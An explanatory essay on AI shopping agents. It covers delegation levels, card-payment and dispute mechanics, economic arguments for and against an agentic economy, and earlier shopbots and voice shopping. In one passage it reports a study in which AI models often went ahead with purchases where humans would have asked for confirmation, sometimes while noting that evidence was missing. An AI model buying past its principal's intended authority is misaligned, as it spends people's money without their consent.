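# Whether an agentic economy is inevitable, and how delegation to AI agents could be made accountable

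## What is an agentic economy, and what does delegating to an AI agent involve?

An agentic economy is one in which AI agents arrange or make a substantial share of transactions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, such as searching, negotiating or paying, rather than only answering questions. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agentic commerce is the part of an agentic economy in which agents buy or sell goods and services. Nobody has fixed how large a share counts as substantial, but officials already use the term "agentic economy". In October the four British regulators that make up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on their preparations for personal AI agents and how existing law applies to these agents.

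An assistant agent acts for a buyer or user, and a service agent acts for a seller or other business. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) imagine a market in which every consumer has an assistant agent, every business has service agents, and these agents exchange messages until they settle a purchase.

A shop with a chatbot falls well short of that. Rothschild and colleagues, all researchers at Microsoft, gave the example of Amazon's Rufus, which customers already on Amazon could ask, in ordinary language, to compare products or look up an old order. Rufus belonged to the seller, and other parties' agents could not connect to it. Some other agents do work across many websites, but often by pointing and clicking as a person would, and the shop has no agent to respond to them. By November 2025 Amazon had also given Rufus an "Auto Buy" function. Rufus is now closer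 to being an agent because it can act as well as answer questions, but a shopper who uses the function is relying on the seller's software to act for them.

### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to carry it out. The amount of authority can vary greatly.

- **The agent advises.** The runner describes what she wants. The agent searches, reads reviews and lists three pairs with their prices. She chooses one, goes to the shop's website and pays.
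- **The agent prepares and the person approves.** The agent picks a pair, checks that the shop has her size, and fills in the basket and the delivery address. She sees the shoes, the shop, the price of £90 and the returns policy, and then confirms or refuses.
- **The agent buys under a standing instruction.** Months earlier she told the agent to replace her shoes after every 800 kilometres, for no more than £100. The agent orders a pair, and she learns of it from the receipt.

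Researchers often divide the scale into more levels, and they don't agree on the labels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver steps in only when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The British regulators, in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), cite that work but name their own five levels after the software's role: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. So "operator" is the least autonomous level on the first scale, where the person operates the agent, and the middle level on the second, where the agent operates a workflow by itself.

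Much of the disagreement about an agentic economy comes from people having different degrees of delegation in mind. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a traveller who asks for a flight to New York next weekend within a budget, and an agent that books it with no further involvement from the traveller. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the shopping agents that consumers were actually meeting as software that searches, compares and starts simple actions "with user confirmation". Both describe agentic commerce, but readers can infer little about one from a forecast about the other.

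Surveys show that more people would let an AI agent help with shopping than would let it buy things on its own. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a poll of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports the same pattern in European research, where people seem comfortable with advice from AI but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money.

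How much to delegate depends on the purchase as well as the person. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) sorts decisions by whether the buyer can state her preferences, whether anyone can check the result, and how much is at stake. A nonstop return flight under $500 suits full delegation, because the request is explicit and it's easy to check whether the ticket meets it. A dress that feels right for a friend's wedding does not, because the buyer works out what she wants partly by looking. Running shoes fall somewhere in between, because size and price are easier to state than comfort.

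### Why people delegate, and what can go wrong

Economists explain the appeal of agents through transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding, comparing, negotiating, contracting and checking in a market. The economist Ronald Coase based a theory of the firm on these costs. For the runner, they are mostly the time spent comparing shoes online. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that people rarely want an agent for its own sake. They want the shoes, and will use an agent if it chooses better than they would, or if it chooses about as well or even slightly worse for far less effort. Advice also lowers these costs, so on this account even the mildest degree of delegation has economic effects.

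Delegation also creates work for the runner, who now has to instruct the agent and check what it did. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. Someone who acts for another person usually knows more about the work than that person can see, and may have different interests. An estate agent who earns a small percentage of the price may prefer a quick sale to waiting for a better offer, and the owner cannot easily tell whether a better offer would have come.

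An AI agent has no financial interest of its own, but the company that supplies it may well earn commissions and can design the agent to increase them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a "bring-your-own" agent, which carries the user's instructions from site to site, from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its visitors and which may steer them towards options that benefit the platform.

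A principal who delegates to an AI agent must also tell it what she wants. In the classic problem, the agent already knows this, and the task is to design a contract that stops it from shirking. Shahidi and colleagues write that the principal may be unable to state her preferences fully, or the agent may misread those she does state. They expect communicating preferences to get harder the more things she cares about. A house buyer, for example, is harder to represent than a seller, because the buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the light, the neighbours and much else, while the seller cares mainly about price and speed.

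Even an agent that has the runner's taste exactly right has to stop at the right moment. To test this, Shimizu and colleagues built scenarios from real purchase and review histories and changed one circumstance at a time: whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern, whether she could return the item, how the price compared with her limit, and whether there was real time pressure. Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the furthest step they would allow without a further check: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. They chose "confirm first" in most cases. The researchers also tested sixteen AI models on such scenarios. The models often went ahead where the people would have held them back, sometimes after reporting in the same output that the evidence was missing.

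The prompt pushed the models somewhat towards acting without asking, since it told them that the user did not want to hear from them unless necessary. The human raters were role-playing with no money at stake, and two of them helped write the paper, so the exact position of the human line is uncertain. It seems much safer to conclude that the line shifts with the returns policy and the quality of the evidence, which means that one person may sensibly want to delegate more for one pair of shoes than for another at the same price.

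### An ordinary card purchase

Most online shopping already depends on a chain of delegated tasks that a person starts. If the runner buys the £90 shoes herself, her payment involves the merchant's bank, a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the issuing bank, which gave her the card.

1. **She decides.** The merchant's checkout page shows the shoes, the total and the terms. She types in her card details, or picks a card she has saved, and presses a button. The merchant takes that press as her agreement to buy.
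2. **The issuing bank identifies her.** The merchant has a name, an address and a card number, any of which a thief could also have. The issuing bank checked who she was when she opened her account, so it can do better. It may send a code to her phone or ask for a fingerprint in its app. European and British rules require a check of this kind for many online payments, with exemptions; in the United States merchants often go without one.
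3. **The issuing bank approves the payment.** The merchant's request travels through its own bank and the card network to the issuing bank, which checks that the card is valid, that she has the money or credit, and that nothing looks like fraud. A yes or no comes back within seconds. The card trade calls this step authorisation, which invites confusion, because the runner gave her own authorisation when she pressed the button.
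4. **The money moves.** The merchant sends the shoes. The network works out what the banks owe one another, the issuing bank pays the merchant's bank, and the merchant receives the price less fees. The runner sees £90 on her statement.

If something goes wrong, she can complain to the merchant or dispute the payment with the issuing bank. The bank asks for a reason: she never made the payment, the shoes never came, they were not as described, or the merchant charged the wrong amount. If the complaint fits the network's rules, the bank starts a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The merchant can accept the chargeback or contest it with evidence, such as a delivery record or proof that the buyer passed the identity check. If the two sides still disagree, the card network can rule on the case.

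Much of this system would work just as well if an agent took the runner's place. Checking a balance and settling payments between banks do not require a human. Four parts, however, are designed for a person who is deciding at the moment of payment. The checkout page shows the price and terms to someone who can read them and change her mind. The code or fingerprint shows that the cardholder is present, which it would no longer do if an agent could supply it unaided. Fraud screening checks the device, the location and sometimes the rhythm of typing, and software that fills in forms at speed can look much like a thief's software.

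The most awkward gap is in the dispute process, which in effect requires a yes-or-no answer to whether the cardholder made the payment. A runner who gave her agent a standing instruction might truthfully say that she told it to buy running shoes but would never have bought these. Her card wasn't stolen, and the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

Subscriptions and saved cards already let merchants charge customers who aren't present. But a subscriber has agreed in advance to a particular merchant and usually to a known price, while a standing instruction to an agent leaves the merchant, item and price open until the agent buys. Engineers hope to govern these open-ended purchases with mandates, which are recorded instructions that specify what an agent may do for its principal and within what limits.

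### Accountability and liability

The runner with the unwanted shoes may ask who will pay for them and who will answer for them. Liability is the legal duty to bear a loss. Accountability is broader and exists when someone can make an identifiable party explain an action, correct it and bear its consequences.

Liability and accountability can each exist without much of the other. When a thief uses a stolen card, the issuing bank may have to refund the customer although it did nothing wrong and cannot explain the purchase. Conversely, the supplier of a shopping agent might open its records, show the runner that the agent had misread a size chart, and fix the fault, while its terms of service still leave her with the £90 loss.

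With AI agents, the harder task may be identifying the party. The DRCF calls this the "many hands" problem, in which one company provides the model, another builds a system on it, and a third offers that system to customers. The regulators also hold that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. A firm therefore cannot blame its software, but this does not settle which of the three firms the runner should write to.

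### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call an agentic economy inevitable may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that it will become possible, meaning that agents will be able to search, bargain and pay well enough for ordinary use. Working products and tests can support this. A stronger claim is that agents will become dominant unless someone acts, because buyers and sellers will choose them for being cheap and convenient. This needs evidence about incentives and adoption, and it can be true even if a law, a boycott or a banking rule changes the outcome. The strongest claim is that nobody could prevent it, which requires evidence that governments, banks and shops would fail if they tried.

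Evidence for the mildest claim is often used to support the boldest, and it should not be. Rothschild and colleagues expect today's limited agents to give way to agents that deal directly with one another, but they still write that the market's shape will depend on technical standards, regulation and the choices of early participants. The CMA described a future of fully autonomous personal agents as "highly uncertain". The card system also gives some reason to doubt that prevention is impossible, because every card payment needs approval from the issuing bank, which can refuse it. However, a bank can refuse only the agents it recognises, and an agent that types in a card number as its owner would is hard to recognise.

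Anyone making one of these claims also needs to specify the degree of delegation. It is a fairly modest prediction that agents will give shopping advice on a large scale, but a very ambitious one, needing far more support, that they will spend most household money under standing instructions and that no government could stop them.

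## Why do some people expect an agentic economy to arrive by default?

People who expect an agentic economy to arrive by default usually argue from costs and incentives. On their account nobody has to plan it. People start using agents because each of them saves some trouble, and markets change as a result. Several writers have contributed parts of the argument, which together run like this:

1. Using a market takes work, such as finding sellers, comparing offers, negotiating and checking.
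2. People do most of that work, and their time is expensive. AI agents can do much of it cheaply.
3. Buyers want the goods and not the shopping, so they will delegate once agents are good enough.
4. Sellers want those buyers' custom, so they make themselves reachable by agents, and markets reorganise.
5. Anyone without an agent then does worse than rivals who have one, so the holdouts adopt agents too.

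The claims about cost are the strongest part of this argument, and the claim about competition is the weakest, even though people rely heavily on it when they call the outcome inevitable.

### The work of using a market

As a student in the early 1930s, Ronald Coase wondered why firms employed managers to coordinate work by giving orders if, as his teachers said, prices coordinate the economy. In 1937 he published his answer, that using prices is itself costly. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) counted inspecting goods and settling disputes among these costs. Firms exist where giving orders costs less than arranging a market deal for every task. Coase also pointed out that an exchange does not happen when it costs more to arrange than the two sides would gain from it.

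Shahidi and colleagues add that these costs are often the costs of human labour, while software can do the same work at very low marginal cost. Agents could therefore replace the person or hired intermediary who does the work today, and could also take on jobs nobody would have bothered with, such as collecting twenty quotes for a minor repair. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a commentary on that work, gives the more extreme example of content sold to machines for less than a cent, a sale no person would stop to approve. So an agentic economy could grow a good deal by adding new trades, without taking over many of the purchases people make now.

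Software cannot do all the work of using a market. An agent can read a thousand reviews of a running shoe but cannot try it on. Settling a dispute requires someone with the power to settle it, and Coase stressed in the same lecture that what people trade are legal rights, so the cost of trading depends heavily on the law. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) observes that AI agents do not yet have the identification and registration systems that allow people and companies to be held to a contract. Agents make it much easier to find and compare products, but they help far less with inspecting them or resolving disputes.

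### When delegating pays

Since people want an agent only for what it gets them, economists call the demand for agents a derived demand. It disappears once using the agent costs more than it saves. A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, puts the costs side by side. A buyer should delegate if

**value of time saved > fee + instructing + checking + (error rate × loss per error)**

Suppose a buyer values her time at $30 an hour and is considering letting an agent buy detergent and a flight. The error rate covers mistakes that get past her checking. The losses are what she would pay for a bulk order of the wrong product, or for a non-refundable ticket on the wrong date. All the figures are invented.

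| | Detergent | Flight |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | $15.00 | $45.00 |
| Agent's fee | −$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Instructing | −$1.00 | −$5.00 |
| Checking | −$2.50 | −$7.50 |
| Expected loss | −$2.40 (4% × $60) | −$36.00 (4% × $900) |
| **Result** | **+$8.60** | **−$4.50** |

Delegating the flight saves three times as much time as delegating the detergent, but it is still a bad idea because a mistake costs fifteen times as much. Even if the agent were free, the result would be −$3.50. A lower error rate could make delegation worthwhile, since the flight breaks even at 3.5%, while the detergent stays worth delegating until the rate passes 18%. Sharing the loss could also make it worthwhile. If the agent's supplier covered $200 of the $900, the buyer would come out $3.50 ahead. The default argument relies on agents being cheap, but for expensive purchases, their reliability and who pays for mistakes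 may matter much more than the fee.

The table overstates the expected loss from delegating because it leaves out the buyer's own mistakes. Rothschild complains that researchers often compare agents with a near-omniscient ideal when they should compare them with the people who would otherwise do the task. If the buyer herself would book the wrong date 1% of the time, the agent adds only three percentage points of error. The extra expected loss is then $27, and delegating the flight gains her $4.50.

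She can also choose how carefully to check. If five more minutes, worth $2.50, would halve the error rate to 2%, the result for the flight rises to +$11. She would then be checking the ticket closely before the agent pays, which is much nearer to approving a purchase than to leaving a standing instruction. So the same figures that count against unattended buying can support using an agent that prepares the purchase and waits for her approval.

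Near the break-even point, a small improvement can change what people do. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking it. In the model, slight changes in the ability of the worker or the AI cause abrupt switches between not delegating, delegating with checks and delegating without checks. Adoption could therefore look stalled for years and then move quickly. Across a population, the switches would probably be more gradual, since people value their time differently and can tolerate different losses.

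Nobody can yet fill in the table with real figures. The time saved is especially uncertain because, as *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes, earlier research offers little evidence of how much people value having particular activities automated. The effort of instructing an agent is also uncertain, since some preferences are hard to put into words.

Economists also seem to disagree about where agents will catch on first. Shahidi and colleagues expect them in high-stakes markets where people already hire human agents, such as property and job search. Rothschild accepts this for the early stages but expects later gains from cheap, very frequent transactions. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, argue that very small tasks may not justify the cost of negotiating, contracting and verifying, while for high-consequence tasks the cost of monitoring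 an AI agent may make it cheaper to delegate to a human.

Rothschild distinguishes assisting with a task from completing the transaction, and that distinction helps reconcile these views. An agent that reads every listing can save a house buyer weeks and still leave her to decide whether to make an offer, but she would be reckless to let it buy the house. The default argument is therefore quite strong for advice on expensive purchases and for cheap purchases made unattended, but rather weak for expensive purchases made unattended.

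### Why sellers might follow

If enough buyers delegate, sellers have a reason to deal with their agents. Rothschild and colleagues think the largest gains will come at this point, from easier communication between buyers and businesses. Their example is someone who wants a new tax preparer but stays with the old one because she would have to explain her finances again. An assistant agent with her records could explain her finances to several firms at once. That would make switching easier, and firms would find it harder to keep customers who stay only to avoid the trouble.

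Rothschild's commentary describes three stages on the way to an agentic economy. People first use agents for single tasks within their existing routines. They then spend the time saved on other parts of the same work. Finally, they rebuild the routines around what agents can do. The third stage comes closest to an agentic economy, and Rothschild says research on it has to be largely theoretical for now.

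Sellers may follow reluctantly. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that lower search costs make consumers better off on average even when sellers can change their prices, but can reduce average seller revenue. When search costs are high, buyers never find some sellers, and the sellers they do find face less competition.

A seller in a crowded market may thus welcome agents because they bring in customers who would have gone elsewhere, even though sellers as a group would earn more if none of them accepted agents. This is a good reason to expect small, little-known shops to accept them, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of a shop that customers would visit anyway or a platform that can confine agents to its own services.

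### The pressure to keep up

The best-known version of the competitive argument predates today's shopping agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) responded to a proposal to make advanced AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which give people information and leave them to act on it. He argued that "agent AIs", which act on their own, would beat tools in any competitive setting.

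His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when one part of it gets faster. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time of a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole decision. As the software gets faster, the human accounts for a larger share of the total time, so a firm gains more by removing the human.

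Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the machine's suggestions. Gwern says that from around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes.

He also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can also choose what data to learn from and how long to think. This argument is more about which AI systems developers will build than about whether people will let those systems spend money.

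The speed argument applies to some purchases much better than others. Suppose a runner spends an hour comparing shoes and two minutes approving the payment. An agent that does the comparing saves her the hour. Letting it pay without her approval would save two more minutes, but the shoes would still take two days to arrive. She loses nothing to a faster buyer, because the shop has plenty of pairs. In share trading, or in a rush for concert tickets, a two-minute delay may mean missing the purchase altogether. A firm that places thousands of small orders a day cannot easily have someone approve each one. The pressure to remove the human is therefore strong for traders and many businesses, but fairly slight for most household shopping.

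Gwern acknowledges that law, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, though he adds that "the pressure will always be there". He also lists a contrary argument by Eric Drexler, who held in 2019 that narrow tools would still win out economically. A later online essay, *AGI isn't just a technology*, cites Gwern's arguments to support its claim that agency "seems inevitable". This claim is stronger than Gwern's, and it concerns general AI, not commerce.

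Buyers also compete with one another. Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one buyer depends on which agents the others have, since some agents may work well together and others may exploit weaker ones. In early bargaining experiments, more capable agents won better deals. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models this competition as an arms race in which each person's success depends partly on a benchmark that rises as everyone uses more AI. They would all prefer a world with less AI use, but none of them wants to fall behind.

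In some markets, though, the person without an agent comes out ahead. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had AI agents and people choose between two roads that each became slower as more of them took it. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, groups of 50 GPT agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With fifteen agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

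Restaurant tables and cheap airline seats are scarce in much the same way as road space in the two-road game. If similar agents all try to book the same ones, some people will do better by looking elsewhere, which would limit adoption rather than make it universal. However, the game is very different from shopping for shoes, and agents built on more varied models might spread out better.

### What "inevitable" means in "Virtual Agent Economies"

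*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a much-cited paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, says that the rapid growth of agent systems and new standards for connecting them signal "the inevitable emergence of a new economic layer". The paper calls this layer a "sandbox economy", meaning a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another.

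They classify such economies by origin and by permeability. People build an intentional economy for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, while an emergent one grows up as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Permeability is how far the agents' markets and the human economy affect each other. A laboratory market with play money would be intentional and almost impermeable, though the researchers say a completely sealed economy would be useless. Agents that use ordinary bank cards in ordinary shops would form an emergent and fully permeable economy, which the researchers acknowledge amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy.

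A design in between might give agents their own currency. In one of the paper's examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way, and the other pays it in agent currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. If regulators controlled the exchange between that currency and ordinary money, a crash among the agents would be less likely to spread. The researchers are worried by the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices.

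They expect the emergent, permeable kind "unless a change is made", though the paper assumes this rather than demonstrating it. They do explain why the change would be hard to make. No single company or government controls how permeable the boundary is. A shop that shut agents out might lose customers to competitors, and would barely reduce the risk to the economy as a whole. Every firm could want stricter limits and still have no reason to go first. Limiting permeability is therefore a collective action problem, in which people who would all gain from acting together fail to do so because each does better by holding back.

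Even with this addition, the default argument supports only the second of the three meanings of "inevitable", that agents will become dominant unless someone acts, and it does so mainly for cheap, frequent and easily checked purchases. It does not show that nobody could prevent the outcome, because people do sometimes solve collective action problems. Coase noted that stock exchanges regulate in great detail what their members may trade, when, and on what terms. After the flash crash, American exchanges and their regulator introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too far too fast. They could do this because only a few exchanges handled the trading. Retail has a huge number of shops but only a few card networks, so limiting agents' payments looks more feasible than limiting their browsing. Hadfield and Koh write more cautiously that agents "may be deployed across the economy"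 in the coming decade, and treat the institutions agents would need as an open question.

### When sensible choices make a market worse

People may well want to intervene, because agents can leave a market worse off even when every user has good reason to adopt one. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a job applicant gains by having AI write a tailored cover letter, but when everyone does it, employers receive so many good letters that they can no longer tell who is keen or able.

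Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs. Before AI writing tools spread, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Afterwards, employers would pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market as if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, but the total gain to workers and employers together fell by only 1%, so the main damage was to the matching of able workers with jobs.

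The simulation may overstate the damage, because employers can look for other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after an AI cover-letter tool arrived on the same platform, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to workers' past jobs instead. But this may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including a worker's reputation on the site, explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. An agent that also sends the applications would make applying even easier than a writing tool does.

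Prices can also be distorted when many agents share a bias, such as a preference for one marketplace. Hadfield and Koh explain that agents' independent mistakes roughly cancel out in a large market, so prices still reflect what people want, but shared biases add up and affect prices too. They also describe a model in which distorted choices lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

The history of online shopping gives another reason for caution. Price dispersion, the charging of different prices for the same thing, largely survived the internet, although many economists had predicted that easy comparison between sellers would end it. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents could remove that obstacle. But when products differ, easier search can raise prices, because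 a buyer who has found exactly what suits her is less inclined to switch for a small saving. Agents that match people to products well could strengthen this effect. Sellers may also respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare, with more fees, conditions and bundles.

In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) simulated this last response in a market with AI buyers and two sellers who could make their prices complicated. Buyers with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, against 69% for buyers who instead received a verified total price. But when the sellers could adapt their pricing, the verified total left consumers with more surplus in the worst outcome for them. Ning's estimates of that advantage ranged from positive to negative when he solved the game again on resampled scenarios, so the experiment doesn't settle which remedy is better. It does show why an agent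 that chooses well from a fixed list of offers can still fail to protect its buyer from sellers who change their offers.

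## Why might it not arrive, or arrive only in part?

Those who expect an agentic economy by default assume that buyers can tell an agent what they want, would rather not shop for themselves, and would save real effort by using one. Sceptics doubt all three assumptions. They also note that people made much the same forecasts about earlier shopping software, and some argue that a society can reject a technology even when individual buyers and sellers would gain from it.

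### Tastes that are hard to state

An agent can rank any two offers for a house seller if it knows little more than how much money she would give up to sell a month sooner. An agent for a buyer who cares about price and nine other features needs to know nine trade-offs like this, including how much she would pay for a shorter commute or a quieter street. It needs to know still more if the features interact, as when a garden matters to her only if there is no park nearby. Economists call the number of features that matter the dimensionality of her preferences. Shahidi and colleagues expect dimensionality to be a key predictor of where people adopt agents, because small errors in reporting many preferences can combine to produce a bad choice.

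Many buyers could not write the list at all. When Visa (2026) launched a benchmark, or standard test, for AI shopping in November, it noted that shoppers often start without knowing what they want. They may want a television, for example, but not know which specifications matter. The test gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks. Each model had to find out the customer's needs through conversation, buy nothing if nothing fitted, and learn enough to justify its choice, so that lucky guesses didn't count. The models passed 57.2% of attempts overall, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that many agents misunderstood preferences or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the television had to suit gaming.

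The gap between the best and worst models suggests that much of this is a matter of skill, which developers can improve. Agents may also learn a user's tastes by observation. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, a house-hunting agent notices that its user keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks, and infers that she cares about light and green space. John Horton, presenting their work at a workshop in 2025, ranked the instructions a buyer might give for a single purchase from specific to general. She could name a brand of barbecue, ask for some kind of barbecue, ask for good food with her family, or ask simply for her family's well-being. Horton predicted that more capable agents would work from more general instructions.

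If an agent learns her taste in houses by watching her look at them, however, she still has to do the looking. For something she buys every month, the agent can learn from her past orders with no extra effort on her part, but a first-time house buyer has no past orders. The objection is therefore strong when an agent buys unfamiliar, complex things unsupervised. It hardly applies when the agent only gives advice, because talking to it may be how she finds out what she wants.

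### Buying one envelope

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut used to tell a story about going out to buy an envelope. In an interview reproduced by the fact-checking site Snopes, his wife asks why he doesn't order a hundred online and keep them in the closet, and he pretends not to hear. On his way to the shop he meets people, gives a passing fire engine the thumbs up and asks a woman what kind of dog she has. He complains that computers will do away with all that, and that their makers forget "we're dancing animals".

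Horton included the story in his slides as a counterpoint to his own argument, under the label "transaction costs as consumption". An economist who values a shopper's time at $30 an hour normally counts an hour of shopping as a $30 loss, but if the shopper enjoys the hour, it should count as a gain. Mintel, a market research firm, finds that many people enjoy the ritual of shopping, and that consumers are far more comfortable with agents buying household goods than beauty products or fashion.

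However, few people enjoy all of their shopping, and an agent that orders the bin bags leaves more time for the bookshop. Horton concluded, "We will only be buying envelopes because we want to." This is a good answer as long as the stationery shop stays open. If most of its customers have agents order from a warehouse instead, the shop may close, and people who liked going there would lose it without being consulted.

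People will probably keep making some kinds of purchases themselves because they enjoy it, but that enjoyment is unlikely to do much to stop them delegating the rest to AI agents. It matters little in business, where people don't buy supplies such as printer toner for pleasure.

### How much is left to save

The newsletter essay *Agentic Commerce is a Collective Hallucination* argues that saved details and mobile wallets such as Apple Pay have largely solved the problem of paying online. It describes a demonstration in which an agent bought a book from Amazon on a single instruction. Buying the book by hand takes about a minute, and the agent might choose the hardback when the buyer wanted the paperback. The essay concludes that agents will probably get complicated purchases wrong and save too little time on simple ones to matter.

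Even writers who expect agents to spread see little benefit in instant checkout. *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades*, another newsletter essay, says that it removes "a friction that barely existed to begin with". Mintel reports that Walmart stopped selling through ChatGPT's checkout because fewer shoppers completed their purchases there.

But one-click payment shortens only one of the eight tasks that Horton lists as part of shopping: forming preferences, gathering information, drawing up a shortlist, predicting what will suit, comparing prices, agreeing terms, paying and arranging delivery, and dealing with returns or disputes. The dilemma also leaves out moderately difficult purchases. Finding the right replacement pump for a dishwasher may take half an hour, but there is one correct answer, and the buyer can check it against the model number.

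An agent can do most shopping tasks and still leave the payment to its user, which considerably weakens forecasts that people will let agents pay because paying is a nuisance. People have a better reason to let an agent pay when the right moment to buy may come while they are asleep.

### The shopping bots of the 1990s

The history of internet shopping bots partly supports the sceptics. According to Smith (2002), in *The Impact of Shopbots on Electronic Markets*, the first was BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting developed in 1995. A shopper typed in the title and artist of a music CD, and the program fetched its price from several online shops. Crowston and MacInnes, in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices*, soon described BargainFinder as "now defunct", but many other shopping bots followed.

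By 1999 the forecasts resembled today's. Taylor (1999), in *Bot Till You Drop*, reported that researchers at MIT and IBM were preparing for shops' pricing bots to haggle with customers' shopping bots over every sale. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that power online was shifting from merchants to consumers. Amazon had paid $180 million for a price-comparison site called Junglee, and in 2000 the technology publisher CNET paid $700 million for another, mySimon.

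Price comparison did change some markets. Smith cites research finding that comparison sites cut term life insurance prices by 8 to 15% between 1995 and 1997. But the bots didn't become the haggling representatives the forecasters had described, and Smith's review of the research suggests why.

Comparison sites could compare prices far more easily than service. In nearly 40,000 book searches on one such site, Dealtime, only 49% of shoppers chose the cheapest offer. Amazon could charge $1.72 more than a little-known shop and still compete equally, and a shop the customer had chosen before had a $2.50 advantage. Shoppers seem to have treated a familiar name as a sign that the book would arrive.

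The bots were also tiresome to use. A typical search took 45 seconds and might return offers from 28 shops. Researchers who put plausible values on the time and effort involved estimated that 90% of customers would do better to go straight to their favourite shop.

Meanwhile, the bots' owners needed money from the sellers. In late 2000 and early 2001, most owners began selling the best positions in their tables. Taylor had already noticed that Amazon's relaunched version of Junglee no longer compared Amazon's book prices with those of other bookshops. Sellers also adapted. On Pricewatch, a site for computer parts, some advertised poor memory chips at very low prices and then steered visitors towards better, more expensive ones. Some shops blocked the bots.

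### Voice orders, buttons and subscriptions

Voice shopping was the next disappointment. MediaPost's *Alexa Hardly Thriving As Commerce Channel* mentions forecasts that it would reach $40 billion a year "in just a few years". Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) summarises an August 2018 report on Amazon's internal figures by The Information, a technology news site. Only 2% of Alexa speakers had been used to buy anything that year, and 90% of people who tried voice shopping didn't try again.

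Amazon disputed the numbers but offered no others. *The Information Says Alexa Struggles with Voice Commerce* (2018) points out that consumer surveys had put the share of smart speaker owners who bought by voice at between 17% and 35%. Part of the gap may come from what people counted as shopping, and from surveys that asked about any past purchase rather than one made that year. Voice shopping was also often clumsy. When staff at GearBrain (2018), a technology website, tried to order kitchen paper towels, Alexa first suggested toilet paper, which they attributed to an earlier purchase.

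Amazon also sold Dash buttons, small devices that a customer could stick to a washing machine and press to reorder one product. Dobush (2019), in *Amazon Kills-Off the Dash Button in Favor of Virtual Reordering*, reports that customers placed nearly 6,000 Dash orders a day in 2017. At busy times, Amazon took that many orders across its whole store in under a minute. Amazon retired the buttons after four years.

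Amazon said its customers were moving from Dash to other kinds of easy reordering, including subscriptions, although sceptics count Dash as a failure of automatic buying. Amazon's Subscribe & Save scheme, which offers up to 15% off recurring orders, accounted for hundreds of millions of orders. A subscription is more automatic than a Dash button, since the customer doesn't have to press anything. Evidently many people will let a shop decide when to charge them if they know the product and get a discount.

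Delegation has spread slowly before. *You've Been Using Agent-Like Capabilities for Decades* reports that the American bank Wells Fargo introduced online bill payment in 1995, and that three years later only 13% of internet users paid bills that way. People worried about trust and losing control of their money. Today the vast majority of American consumers pay bills online. Robo-advisers, which invest people's savings automatically, have existed since 2008, but only 5 to 15% of American investors use them.

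### What language models change

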